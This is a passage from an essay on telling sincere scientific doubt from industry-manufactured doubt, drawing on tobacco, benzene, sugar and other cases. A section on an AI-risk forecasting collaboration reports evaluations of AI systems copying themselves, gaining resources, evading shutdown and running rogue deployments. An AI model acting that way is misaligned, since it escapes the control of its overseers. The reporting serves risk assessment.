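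Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated these routes better than earlier studies by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. One pair was the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac. According to ScienceBlog, Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that its manufacturer alone had funded, but in only one of three others. Three trials are too few to show much, but Oostrom's first analysis covered 509. Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials* reports that removing the effect of sponsorship would roughly halve a sponsored drug's apparent advantage. The trials' observable features didn't explain the effect, but unpublished results accounted for an important part of it. Oostrom suggests that researchers might overcome the bias by registering their trials before they begin, which makes missing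 results easier to notice.

Some of the influence comes after the results are in, when they are interpreted. Cochrane found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies. The painkiller Vioxx shows how this can happen. In one trial, patients on Vioxx had more than twice as many heart attacks as patients on another painkiller, naproxen. Either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing more than half of them. Cardiologists paid by Vioxx's maker favored the naproxen explanation, although no known drug prevents heart attacks anywhere near that well. A later trial against a placebo showed that Vioxx was to blame. American Educator gives the episode as an example of motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they would like to believe. If that is right, the cardiologists sincerely doubted that Vioxx was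 to blame, even though their mistake suited the company.

### Selecting researchers who already agree

Money can even bias a whole field without changing anybody's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and counted deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

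The drug companies mostly funded researchers who measured beats. The money helped those researchers publish more, and some went on to write textbooks and advise regulators. The companies held a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. When Winkle later noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had killed an estimated tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

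Morganroth had recommended the same methods before taking industry money. He could truthfully say that the money hadn't changed his views. Conflicts of interest existed, but Holman and Bruner think they were not the main cause of the disaster. To check whether such a process could work with no corruption at all, they built a computer model:

1. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments. Treatment A, doing without the drug, succeeds 50% of the time. Treatment B, the drug, succeeds 45% of the time.
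2. Each researcher has slightly different methods, which make the treatments look better or worse than they are.
3. In every round, researchers test whichever treatment they currently think is better. They share results with their contacts and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. At the start each can run between 50 and 100 trials a round.
4. A company funds anyone whose methods make B look more than 3 percentage points better than it is. The money pays for 20 extra trials a round in one version and 100 in another.
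5. Each round there is a 2% chance that somebody leaves. A newcomer takes over the methods of one of the remaining researchers, and the more trials a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy them.

The last step accounts for much of the effect. If researcher k runs E_k trials, the probability that a newcomer copies k is E_k divided by the total that all the remaining researchers run. Suppose 19 researchers remain and each runs 75 trials. Each then has a 1 in 19 chance of being copied, about 5%. If a company pays for one of them to run another 100 trials, that researcher's chance rises to 175/1,525, or about 11%.

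In the simulations, company funding made the researchers less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger payments strengthened this effect. The effect disappeared when everyone used the same methods, because the company had nobody to favour. Adding a public agency that funded the most productive researchers made the problem worse, because company money had helped some of them qualify. The public money helped only when the agency ignored company-funded trials in deciding whom to support.

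The model shows that this can happen among honest, rational researchers, but not how often it does. The two treatments differ by only 5 points, so fairly small differences in method can make the worse one look better. The heart drugs seem to be a real example, and the tobacco campaign seems to be partly one too, since Hill & Knowlton sought out scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer.

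Industrial selection changes what a funding tie means. Scientists in industry often object that they trained at the same universities as their critics and are just as honest. A judge can accept this and still distrust the balance of published opinion in a field, because the company has chosen whose views get the most attention. The date of a tie therefore also matters, since a view that came before the money is more likely to be sincere, although that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

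### Front groups

A front group lets a company fund an argument without appearing to make it. In 1992 the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen. The following year Philip Morris and a public relations firm, APCO, set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. A former governor of New Mexico chaired it, and its planners hoped reporters would turn to it when they wanted to question a scientific study. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) summarises how Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz reconstructed this history from company files. The coalition was meant to look like a grassroots body of scientists and policymakers. It also took up other subjects, including global warming, which made the link with tobacco harder to see.

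A call for sound science is unobjectionable, but the standard that Philip Morris promoted alongside the coalition, called "Good Epidemiology Practices", revealed the sponsor's interest. Under the company's version, officials would disregard any relative risk below 2, meaning any increase in risk of less than 100%. A large European study then under way eventually found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%. The proposed rule would have excluded that result, however many more studies confirmed it.

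An honest epidemiologist could have partly sympathized with the rule, since small increases in risk are hard to tell apart from the effects of flaws in a study. But a small increase in a risk that millions of people face can mean many deaths, and the rule left out evidence from outside epidemiology. Some of the coalition's supporters probably cared about good research and did not know who had started the coalition. Between 1994 and 2000, Philip Morris was connected to apparently independent seminars on the standards in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China.

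Front groups tend to have names that reveal little about who is behind them. Beer producers created the Alcohol Beverage Medical Research Foundation, and the diesel industry created the Mining Awareness Research Group, according to the Lown Institute's *How bad science sows doubt*. The money may also pass through more than one organisation. BMJ Open retracted a paper after learning that the paper's listed funder received sponsorship from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International fully funded, according to Scimex's *Tobacco industry-backed research is still being published*. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* reports that one of the foundation's grantees told a New Zealand parliamentary committee that studies had not proven that cigarette smoke in cars causes disease.

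A judge who meets an unfamiliar group should therefore ask who funds its funder, whether the group appeared soon after a threat to some industry, and whether it will name its donors. Many honest charities keep donors' names private, so a refusal proves little. Researchers can also acquire industry ties without seeking them. Wytse van den Bosch, a Dutch researcher, had a grant from the drug company Vectura when Philip Morris International bought the company in 2021. The grant dated from 2018, so it isn't evidence of what he thought of tobacco.

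### What a funding tie cannot settle

Knowing who paid for an argument doesn't refute it. In 1986, P. N. Lee, the consultant in the Japanese study, pooled the published research on passive smoking and lung cancer and estimated that passive smoking raised the risk by about 30%. In *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986), Peto and Doll put the increase at between 20% and 50% and noted that Lee's figure was consistent with theirs. They disagreed about what it meant. Lee maintained in *Passive smoking* (1986) that any effect was "at most small, and may not exist at all", whereas Peto and Doll thought people must assume that passive smoking caused some cancers. Lee's consultancy was a good reason not to take his interpretation on trust, but anyone could check his calculation. In a review of *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality* (1993), Law rightly complained that this later book by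 Lee didn't mention the consultancy, since readers needed to know which parts to check.

Funded critics sometimes find real mistakes, too. The tobacco industry attacked the EPA's report on second-hand smoke, and the agency revised it because some of the criticisms were valid. Bero thinks that the revisions improved the report, and that the number of industry comments probably delayed it. Michaels argues that people should discard reviews by scientists whose business is supplying the conclusions a sponsor needs, which goes further than this evidence supports. It is sensible to ignore the overall verdict of such a review, but readers who discard the whole document will miss any errors it correctly identifies.

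Critics of industry also have funders, from cancer charities to the philanthropists who pay for much AI safety research. Bero expects public health groups to emphasise harm, just as companies play it down, though companies usually have more money to spend on their message. The research on funding effects deserves the same scrutiny. Bero helped to write the tobacco, sweetener and Cochrane studies, and has had grants from the American Cancer Society, but Oostrom found the same pattern without her, as did Bes-Rastrollo's team. Funders can also work against each other. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) points out that while the sugar industry was paying for research on fat and heart disease, egg and dairy groups were paying for research on sugar and heart disease.

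A scientist may want to protect a theory, a reputation or a political cause, as Linus Pauling seems to have done when he argued that quasicrystals were ordinary crystals. Disclosure forms don't record such commitments, but they can bias someone as badly as money can. In a large and varied field these biases may partly cancel out, because different scientists are attached to different theories, whereas everyone on a company's payroll has a reason to lean the same way. The biases won't cancel out if most of the field shares the same politics or learned the same theory.

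A funding tie is also weaker evidence when nearly everybody has one. Holman and Bruner note that the companies that make industrial chemicals do most of the safety research on them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of people who manufacture doubt have a tie to the affected industry, and that a judge initially sees a 10% chance that a particular doubter is manufacturing doubt. If 10% of sincere experts in the field have such ties, finding one has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability to 50%. If 75% do, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises only to about 12%. The judge would then learn more from a narrower question, such as whether the speaker's pay depends on this particular chemical, since a toxicologist at a firm that doesn't sell it has much less reason to defend it.

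## Asking whether the doubter proposes a way to settle the question

A toxicologist with no stake in a chemical and a publicist for its manufacturer may both say that more research is needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of sincere doubters say this and 95% of people who manufacture doubt do. The likelihood ratio is then 95/90, or about 1.06, and a listener learns almost nothing from hearing it. A call for research becomes more informative when the speaker adds some of the following:

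- A named test. Somebody can carry out "a blood study of workers exposed to less than 1 part per million", but nobody can carry out "better science".
- A result that would change the speaker's mind.
- A date. Without one, the speaker can call the research unfinished for decades.
- Access to data. Companies often hold the only good records of who came into contact with their products.
- Support for whoever runs the test, including critics, without control over what they publish.

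A sincere doubter usually wants to know the answer, but someone running a doubt campaign has reason to avoid proposing a way to settle the question, because a good test might end the dispute.

### A scale of proposals

Proposals can be graded by how much the speaker has committed to:

1. The speaker calls for more research and says nothing else.
2. The speaker says what is missing from the existing evidence.
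3. The speaker names a feasible test, and says who could run it and by when.
4. The speaker also says in advance which result would change their mind, and roughly how much.
5. The speaker helps to get the test done, by handing over data or paying for work that someone else controls.
6. The speaker and an opponent design the test together and agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean.

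Richard Muller reached about the fifth level. He named the gaps in the temperature record, and his team filled them. Anthony Watts reached the fourth when he promised to accept whatever Muller's team found, but he later objected to the result. Anyone assessing a doubter should therefore grade the proposal when the doubter makes it, and check later whether the doubter kept to it.

The speaker's resources also matter. A retired chemist with a blog can't pay for a study of 10,000 workers, so reaching the third or fourth level is a good result. A large company has less excuse for stopping at the second level.

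### Research that could not answer the question

The tobacco companies seemed to go well beyond the first level in 1954, when they promised to pay for research. Their committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, gave scientists hundreds of millions of dollars over the following decades. Much of the money went to basic biology, such as genetics, immunology and tumour development. Some of this work was very good, but a study of the immune system, for example, would hardly have settled whether cigarettes cause cancer, whatever it found. In 1974 Alexander Spears, a senior scientist at Lorillard, wrote in an internal memo that the industry had not chosen its joint research programmes to meet specific scientific goals. He listed public relations and preparation for lawsuits among the actual purposes.

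An outsider can spot this without the memo by checking whether any result from the funded projects would make the funder concede. A single grant for basic biology proves nothing, since cancer charities fund the same kind of work. It is much stronger evidence that companies that said they wanted to know whether smoking causes cancer spent so much of their research money on other questions.

### A study with its conclusions written in advance

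The benzene industry's proposal was more specific. Benzene, a chemical found in crude oil and petrol, can cause leukaemia. The Center for Public Integrity's *A dozen dirty documents* reports that a 1948 review prepared for the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, concluded that the only absolutely safe concentration was zero. Half a century later, the dispute was about low exposures and which other cancers benzene might cause. After the US National Cancer Institute published a study of Chinese workers in 1997, the API organised a group of oil companies to pay for a study in Shanghai. The Environmental News Network's *Petroleum Industry Funds Challenge to Benzene Study* puts the cost at more than $27 million.

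On paper this reached the third level, and the companies were paying. The question was also partly open. A spokesman for the US workplace safety agency said the agency and the National Cancer Institute agreed that workers exposed to 1 part per million or less needed more study.

But in its fundraising papers, the API promised the companies "a tremendous economic benefit" from data they could use against "onerous regulations". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fossil Fuel Companies Distorted the Science about the Dangers of Benzene* reports that the papers also listed expected outcomes before the study began, including that the existing workplace limits posed no significant risk. The API described the study as independent, yet a draft plan gave the final say on methods to a committee with one member from each sponsoring company.

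Predicting a result is fine, and writing the prediction down beforehand makes it harder to fudge later. But the API advertised benefits that depended on its reassuring prediction being right, and the people who would gain from that result could overrule the scientists on methods.

These documents are not neutral evidence, since the Union of Concerned Scientists is an advocacy group and many of the papers came out in lawsuits by sick workers. They also don't show that the study's findings were wrong. Sherilyn Gross, one of the study's scientists, later reviewed it with Dennis Paustenbach, and they disclosed who had paid for the study and that they worked for a consulting firm that advises corporations and law firms. The draft plan gives readers a reason to start by checking the methodological choices that the sponsors could have influenced.

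### Demands for data that keep evidence out

Asking for the data is normally a good sign, because people who want to settle a question usually want to see it. But critics can also demand data to exclude studies whose data cannot be published. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that people in American cities with more fine-particle pollution died sooner. Their Six Cities study had followed about 8,000 adults for 14 years or more, and they had promised to keep the participants' medical details private. When the EPA used the study to set limits on particles in 1997, industry groups and their allies in Congress demanded the raw data. Opponents of the limits came to call such research "secret science".

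The researchers let others check their work without breaking their promise by giving the data to the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry fund jointly. The institute's team reanalysed the study and in 2000 largely confirmed the original findings.

The demand for public data continued anyway. In 2018 the EPA's head, Scott Pruitt, proposed a rule that would generally have stopped the agency from relying on important health studies unless outsiders could get the data and check the results. The milder final version, issued in January 2021, required the agency to give such studies less weight. Within a month, a federal judge in Montana threw out the rule at the request of the new administration's EPA. The judge ruled on the agency's legal authority and how quickly the rule had taken effect, not on whether it was good science policy. An executive order of May 2025 again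 directed federal agencies to publish the data behind influential science, with an exception for sensitive personal information.

Some supporters of the rule sincerely wanted research that others could reproduce, and hidden data can conceal mistakes. But in 1996 a lawyer advising the cigarette company R. J. Reynolds had recommended pressing for new procedures on how agencies use science, because the company had little chance of winning an argument about second-hand smoke itself.

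A judge can ask whether the people demanding data would accept a check by a trusted third party. Someone worried about errors should be fairly satisfied with a competent independent reanalysis, so anyone who still wants the study excluded after one needs another reason. The judge can also ask whether the people demanding data would apply the same rule to confidential industry studies that they like.

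### Adversarial collaboration

The sixth level is called adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to promote. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe it as a process in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. The opponents first describe each other's views until both sides accept the descriptions. They then look for a test on which they expect different results, and agree before collecting data on how each result should change their views. A neutral umpire often holds them to the agreement.

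Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, describes a typical case. Psychologists disagreed about whether conservatives are slower than liberals to change their beliefs when they see evidence. The rivals tested whether the right is more rigid, both sides are equally rigid, or extremists of either kind are the most rigid. They registered their plans in advance and ran two studies with a total of 6,181 Americans. The differences they found were very small, which left little support for strong claims about either side.

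Somebody manufacturing doubt would find it hard to fake a willingness to run a joint test with an opponent, because they would have to state their position precisely, share control of the test, and let the opponent publish the result if it went against them.

### The project on AI and extinction

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, tried the method on a much harder question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024.

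The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued online and held regular one-to-one calls where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both groups could present the other side's best arguments much as that side would have.

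The two groups still hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public having begun to take the risk more seriously, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

The participants also searched for "cruxes", meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their forecasts. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into precise questions. Each participant then estimated the chance of a yes, and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it came. These were some of the medians:

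| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned) | Chance of yes (sceptics) | Forecast if yes (concerned) | Forecast if yes (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Will three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
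| Will AI solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems? | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The question about copying and shutdown did the most to bring the two groups together. It named METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, as a judge. One pair of participants shows how small the effect was. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, while Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart. After a yes they would be about 30 points apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. After a no they would be about 19 points apart. Combining their two estimates gives a 22% chance of a yes, so the gap they should expect is:

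0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

That is about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who use a logarithmic measure, put the reduction at about 5%. Most of the reduction would come from years passing without the dangerous abilities appearing, which would reassure the concerned group.

Each group expected to learn the most, among the questions due by 2030, from one about whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. This question was also the most likely to push the groups further apart.

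In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, both groups behaved as sincere doubters should by saying what would change their minds and spending weeks looking for better tests. The institute also invited readers to suggest stronger questions. But the organisers had chosen people who seemed collaborative, so the project doesn't show how a company with a product to protect would have behaved.

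It also showed that people are poor at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely change their forecasts, yet several lowered those forecasts when policymakers began paying attention. A doubter who doesn't react as they predicted may simply have misjudged themselves.

### What has happened to the questions

Most of the questions run until 2030, but the one about mathematics already has an answer. Its list included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, among them the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified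 it with several proof-checking programs. A panel makes the formal ruling, but the answer is clearly yes. Both groups had thought this unlikely, though the sceptics, at 20%, came closer than the concerned group, at 10%. In the institute's earlier tournament, the more sceptical group was further off. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

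In 2023, the median sceptic said that a result like the Riemann proof would move their forecast only from 0.10% to 0.12%, so a sceptic who is unmoved by the proof today isn't necessarily raising the evidential threshold. Writing down in advance what would count as evidence also protects honest doubters, because they can show that they haven't changed the rules.

The question about copying and shutdown is still open, although the evidence increasingly points to yes. In tests from the third quarter of 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models were good at the early steps of copying themselves, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have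 started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

Whether this counts as evading shutdown depends on how one reads the question. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether copies of an AI restarting one another would be enough, or whether the AI would have to break into secure computing clusters, which is far harder. The two sides could agree on every fact in 2030 and still dispute the answer. The choice of judge matters too. METR depends on the companies for access, and it let them withdraw silently from its 2026 assessment. It also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

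### Questions that cannot be tested in time

Sometimes nobody can propose a decisive test. Many cancers appear decades after exposure, and researchers can't ethically give people a suspected poison to see what happens. In the AI project, when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. No result in 2030 could settle that disagreement. The updating rule also means that someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that evidence will later raise their estimate to 1%.

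A doubter who doesn't name a decisive test may still be sincere. Suppose that 40% of sincere doubters name a test and a result that would change their minds, but only 10% of people manufacturing doubt do. Naming them then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 4, while failing to name them multiplies the odds of manufactured doubt by only 90/60, or 1.5. That failure should count for even less when the question is hard to test.

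A judge can still ask for something smaller than a decisive test. The participants in the AI project couldn't find a result that would settle the matter, but they could say which results would shift their views a little, and in which direction. A company that doubts a slow-acting harm could release its workers' health records or agree on an early warning sign to watch for. Governments can sometimes require the missing evidence, as some proposed rules for AI companies would. A speaker who refuses even these partial steps, especially one who holds the relevant data, gives more reason for suspicion than one who can't think of an experiment.

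Doubters who say that a question can't be settled in time can't reasonably ask a regulator to wait for more research, since by their own account it will arrive too late. They can still argue that acting would cost more than it is likely to save, but that is a claim about how much evidence should be required before acting.

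## Recognising misleading tactics and sound research used to distract

Regulators who can't wait for a decisive test have to judge the arguments already in front of them. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) lists 28 tactics that doubt campaigns use. The list is a good record of what such campaigns do, but it is much less useful for distinguishing them from honest critics.

### Twenty-eight tactics from five campaigns

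Goldberg and Vandenberg studied five cases, which they had already reviewed in *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019). Three were the tobacco, sugar and coal industries. The coal industry avoided compensating many miners with black lung disease. The fourth case was Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine and attacked a scientist whose research suggested that atrazine disrupts the hormones of aquatic animals. The fifth was the Marshall Institute, the think tank that blamed the sun for global warming, together with some scientists associated with it.

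They began with tobacco, reading internal documents, books, journal articles and journalism, and wrote down every deceptive method they found. Then they did the same for the other four, adding tactics and adjusting the definitions as they went. A tactic counted if the documents showed an organisation using it or planning to. Five tactics turned up in every case:

- Attacking study design, which means stressing flaws that make little difference to the result.
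- Recruiting reputable supporters, such as doctors, scientists or politicians.
- Misrepresenting data, for example by picking out the favourable part or designing a study to fail.
- Using hyperbolic or absolute language, including labels like "junk science".
- Influencing government, by getting improperly close to regulators and pressing for favourable policies.

Another six tactics appeared in four of the five cases, including suppressing incriminating information and blaming other causes. Some tactics that people readily associate with doubt campaigns were less common. For instance, only two of the five organisations attacked their opponents' reputations.

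Goldberg and Vandenberg also considered which audiences each tactic suits: scientists and doctors, government, the courts, or the general public. They thought five tactics could work on all four, namely recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, suppressing information, using hyperbole and blaming other causes. Many others would work on three. Exploiting people's ignorance of science is unlikely to fool scientists, and personal attacks and borrowed credentials do badly in court, where judges can exclude them. A few tactics suit only one audience. Courting the mass media is meant for the public, and attacking study design for scientists, because following the criticism takes some training.

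People can be impressed by a technical criticism without understanding it. In 1954 the tobacco companies told newspaper readers that scientists had questioned the mouse experiments, and Philip Morris later wanted regulators to disregard studies that found small increases in risk. It is a mildly bad sign if a critic keeps taking a technical criticism to the newspapers and never to a journal, where specialists could answer it, although outsiders sometimes can't get journal editors to listen.

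### Why the catalogue can't identify a campaign

Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that the five shared tactics together give the strongest indication that an industry is manufacturing doubt, but their evidence can't support this. They chose the five cases because others had already documented them well as examples of deception, and they didn't examine any honest critics for comparison. The study therefore gives some evidence of how often campaigns use a tactic but none of how often sincere people do, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires both rates.

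Suppose, with invented numbers, that all doubt campaigns and 90% of sincere critics attack study design. That tactic then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Suppose also that 40% of campaigns but only 4% of sincere critics spread rumours about their opponents' private lives. That tactic has a ratio of 10. Ranking tactics by how many campaigns use them would put attacks on study design first, even though they are almost no help in telling campaigns from sincere critics.

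Richard Muller's case shows how easily a sincere doubter could appear to be using the shared tactics. He criticised the design of earlier temperature studies, took his criticisms to Congress, and later changed his mind, which he called a "total turnaround". Health campaigners also recruit famous doctors, lobby governments and exaggerate.

Most of the definitions avoid this problem only by requiring that the criticism be unjustified. Attacking study design counts if the flaws have "only minimal effects on outcomes", and questioning causality counts if the critic does it inappropriately, despite strong evidence. To apply these definitions, a reader must already know that the flaws are minor or the evidence is strong, and a reader who knows that has little need of the list. Without that knowledge, the reader can see only that somebody criticised a study.

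Five cases is also a very small sample. If just 55% of all doubt campaigns used a tactic, five campaigns picked at random would all use it about 5% of the time. These five weren't independent either, since the tobacco committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the sugar companies' foundation.

Historians disagree about one of the five. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body, secretly paid for a review by Harvard scientists that discounted evidence linking sugar to heart disease. When researchers published the documents in 2016, the nutritionist Marion Nestle called them a "smoking gun", according to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied that there was no smoking gun and no sugar conspiracy, according to Columbia Mailman School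 of Public Health's *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat*. The secrecy is hard to defend, and the sugar trade group conceded that the foundation should have been more open. But Johns and Oppenheimer doubt that the money changed the course nutrition science was already taking.

Goldberg and Vandenberg accept much of this. They warn that some of the 28 tactics have legitimate uses, that a health advocate with good evidence may still exaggerate, and that the tactics shouldn't all have the same weight. For example, they think suppressing information is stronger evidence than hosting a conference. But that is hard to reconcile with their reliance on the five shared tactics, which don't include suppression.

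### Which tactics should carry weight

Nobody has measured how often sincere critics use each tactic. Until somebody does, a judge can ask whether a person who only wanted the right answer would have much reason to use it. These are rough judgements made on that basis:

| Tactic | Cases (of five) | Reasons a sincere critic might have | Likely weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing incriminating results | 4 | Few, if the results bear on the question | Strong |
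| Hiding who is involved | 3 | Fear of retaliation, or privacy | Fairly strong |
| Misrepresenting data | 5 | Honest bias in choosing examples | Moderate, but strong if a study was designed to fail |
| Attacking opponents' reputations | 2 | Anger, or a real concern about misconduct | Moderate |
| Blaming other causes | 4 | Scientists have to test rival explanations | Weak |
| Influencing government | 5 | Anyone who cares about a policy may lobby | Weak, unless done secretly |
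| Recruiting reputable supporters | 5 | Good arguments attract experts too | Very weak |
| Hyperbolic language | 5 | Strong feelings, or inexperience | Very weak |
| Attacking study design | 5 | Referees do this to every paper they read | Almost none |

Criticism of methods ranks lowest because science depends on it. Etzel, Grandjean and Ozonoff (2021) complain in *Environmental epidemiology in a crossfire* that critics increasingly highlight the weaknesses of epidemiology to explain away its conclusions. That may well be true, but readers cannot tell what a critic hopes to achieve from a list of weaknesses alone.

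A judge can learn more by asking which way a flaw biases the result, and by how much. If researchers make random errors in recording who was exposed to a chemical, the exposed and unexposed groups get mixed up, which usually makes a real link with disease look weaker. A critic who cites such errors to dismiss a link the study found probably has the effect backwards. Many honest people make that mistake once, but someone who keeps making it after a statistician has explained it is either not listening or not sincere.

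Suppression ranks high among misleading tactics, but real cases are seldom clear-cut. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) describes an experiment that the Sugar Research Foundation called Project 259. In 1968 the foundation began paying W. F. R. Pover, of the University of Birmingham, to find out whether gut bacteria explained why sugar and starch affect blood fats differently. An early result was that the urine of sugar-fed rats contained less of a substance that inhibits an enzyme. Other scientists had associated high levels of that enzyme with bladder cancer.

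By August 1970 Pover had promising results on blood fats too, and needed about 12 more weeks of funding. The foundation had paid for 27 months, but stopped after one of its executives rated the project's value as "nil". Kearns and colleagues could find no published results. They point out that the industry had reason to be nervous, because American regulators had just withdrawn approval from cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, after rats fed large amounts developed bladder tumours.

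Finding an enzyme in rat urine is far from finding a tumour, and Kearns and colleagues admit that they don't know why Pover never published. He may have failed to find other funding, or the finished work may not have been good enough. But neither possibility explains why the foundation stopped paying so close to the end. A funder that wanted the answer would probably have paid for another 12 weeks unless it had lost confidence in the work, and the surviving reports give no sign that it had.

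Scientists with nothing to hide also leave studies unpublished, often because the results were dull or the money ran out, so one unpublished study is weak evidence of concealment. Those explanations are much less plausible if a company publishes its reassuring studies but repeatedly leaves the worrying ones unpublished.

The tactics that deserve the most weight are the hardest to see. Goldberg and Vandenberg say that documents from lawsuits were essential to their five cases. During a dispute, an outsider mostly sees the criticism, the experts and the strong language, which honest people also use.

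### Coca-Cola and exercise

Some campaigns are hard to catch even with a complete list of dishonest tactics, because most of what they say is true. In 2015 the New York Times revealed that Coca-Cola had spent $1.5 million to create the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who presented obesity as a matter of balancing calories consumed against calories burned. People do gain weight when they take in more energy than they use, and exercise is good for them, but the network's message drew attention to exercise and away from sugary drinks.

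Coca-Cola's proposal for the network became public after US Right to Know, a consumer group, made a freedom of information request. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018), which a member of the group co-wrote, quotes the proposal at length. The proposal described a "growing war between the public health community and private industry" and called for the network to "change the conversation" about obesity. The network was to avoid attacking its opponents' views directly and to "play offence with alternative solutions". It would serve as an "honest broker" in a campaign "akin to a political campaign". In March 2014 a Coca-Cola executive wrote to two of the scientists that the company needed to be "hands-off" as the network got going.

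A company could sincerely believe that exercise deserves more attention, and the proposal also mentions reducing obesity. But it specified in advance that the network's "consistent message" would be that energy balance was the only framework that made sense. An honest broker would need to be free to reach another conclusion.

The network was a small part of the company's spending on science. In *Coca-Cola*, Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018) found 389 articles, published in 169 journals between 2008 and 2016, that acknowledged funding from the company. They used software to sort the abstracts by topic, and more than half fell under energy balance, physical activity, diabetes or obesity. They conclude from this that most of the support went to physical activity and disregarded diet. That goes too far, because a study of diabetes need not be about exercise, and they didn't compare these articles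 with nutrition research in general. The proposal is much better evidence of what the company wanted.

O'Connor and Freeborn pointed out that the egg, dairy and sugar industries were funding research on each other's products. They call this kind of campaign industrial distraction, which means funding or spreading accurate research to draw attention away from a harm that the funder causes. The tobacco industry did the same when it publicised asbestos, air pollution and coal smoke as other causes of lung disease, which they are. Industrial distraction often works through industrial selection, in which a company funds scientists who were already studying the other cause.

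### Why a rational listener changes their mind

O'Connor and Freeborn show that accurate research on exercise can mislead even a careful person. They use a small causal network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Suppose a listener thinks it 60% likely that sugary drinks are driving obesity and 40% likely that inactivity is. The listener treats the two claims as independent, so either, both or neither could be true.

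The listener also needs to know how probable a rise in obesity would be in each case. In the figures that O’Connor and Freeborn use, it is 10% if neither claim is true, 80% if just one is, and 90% if both are. Multiplying the probabilities gives:

| Drinks a cause? | Inactivity a cause? | Probability at the start | Chance that obesity rises | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
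| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
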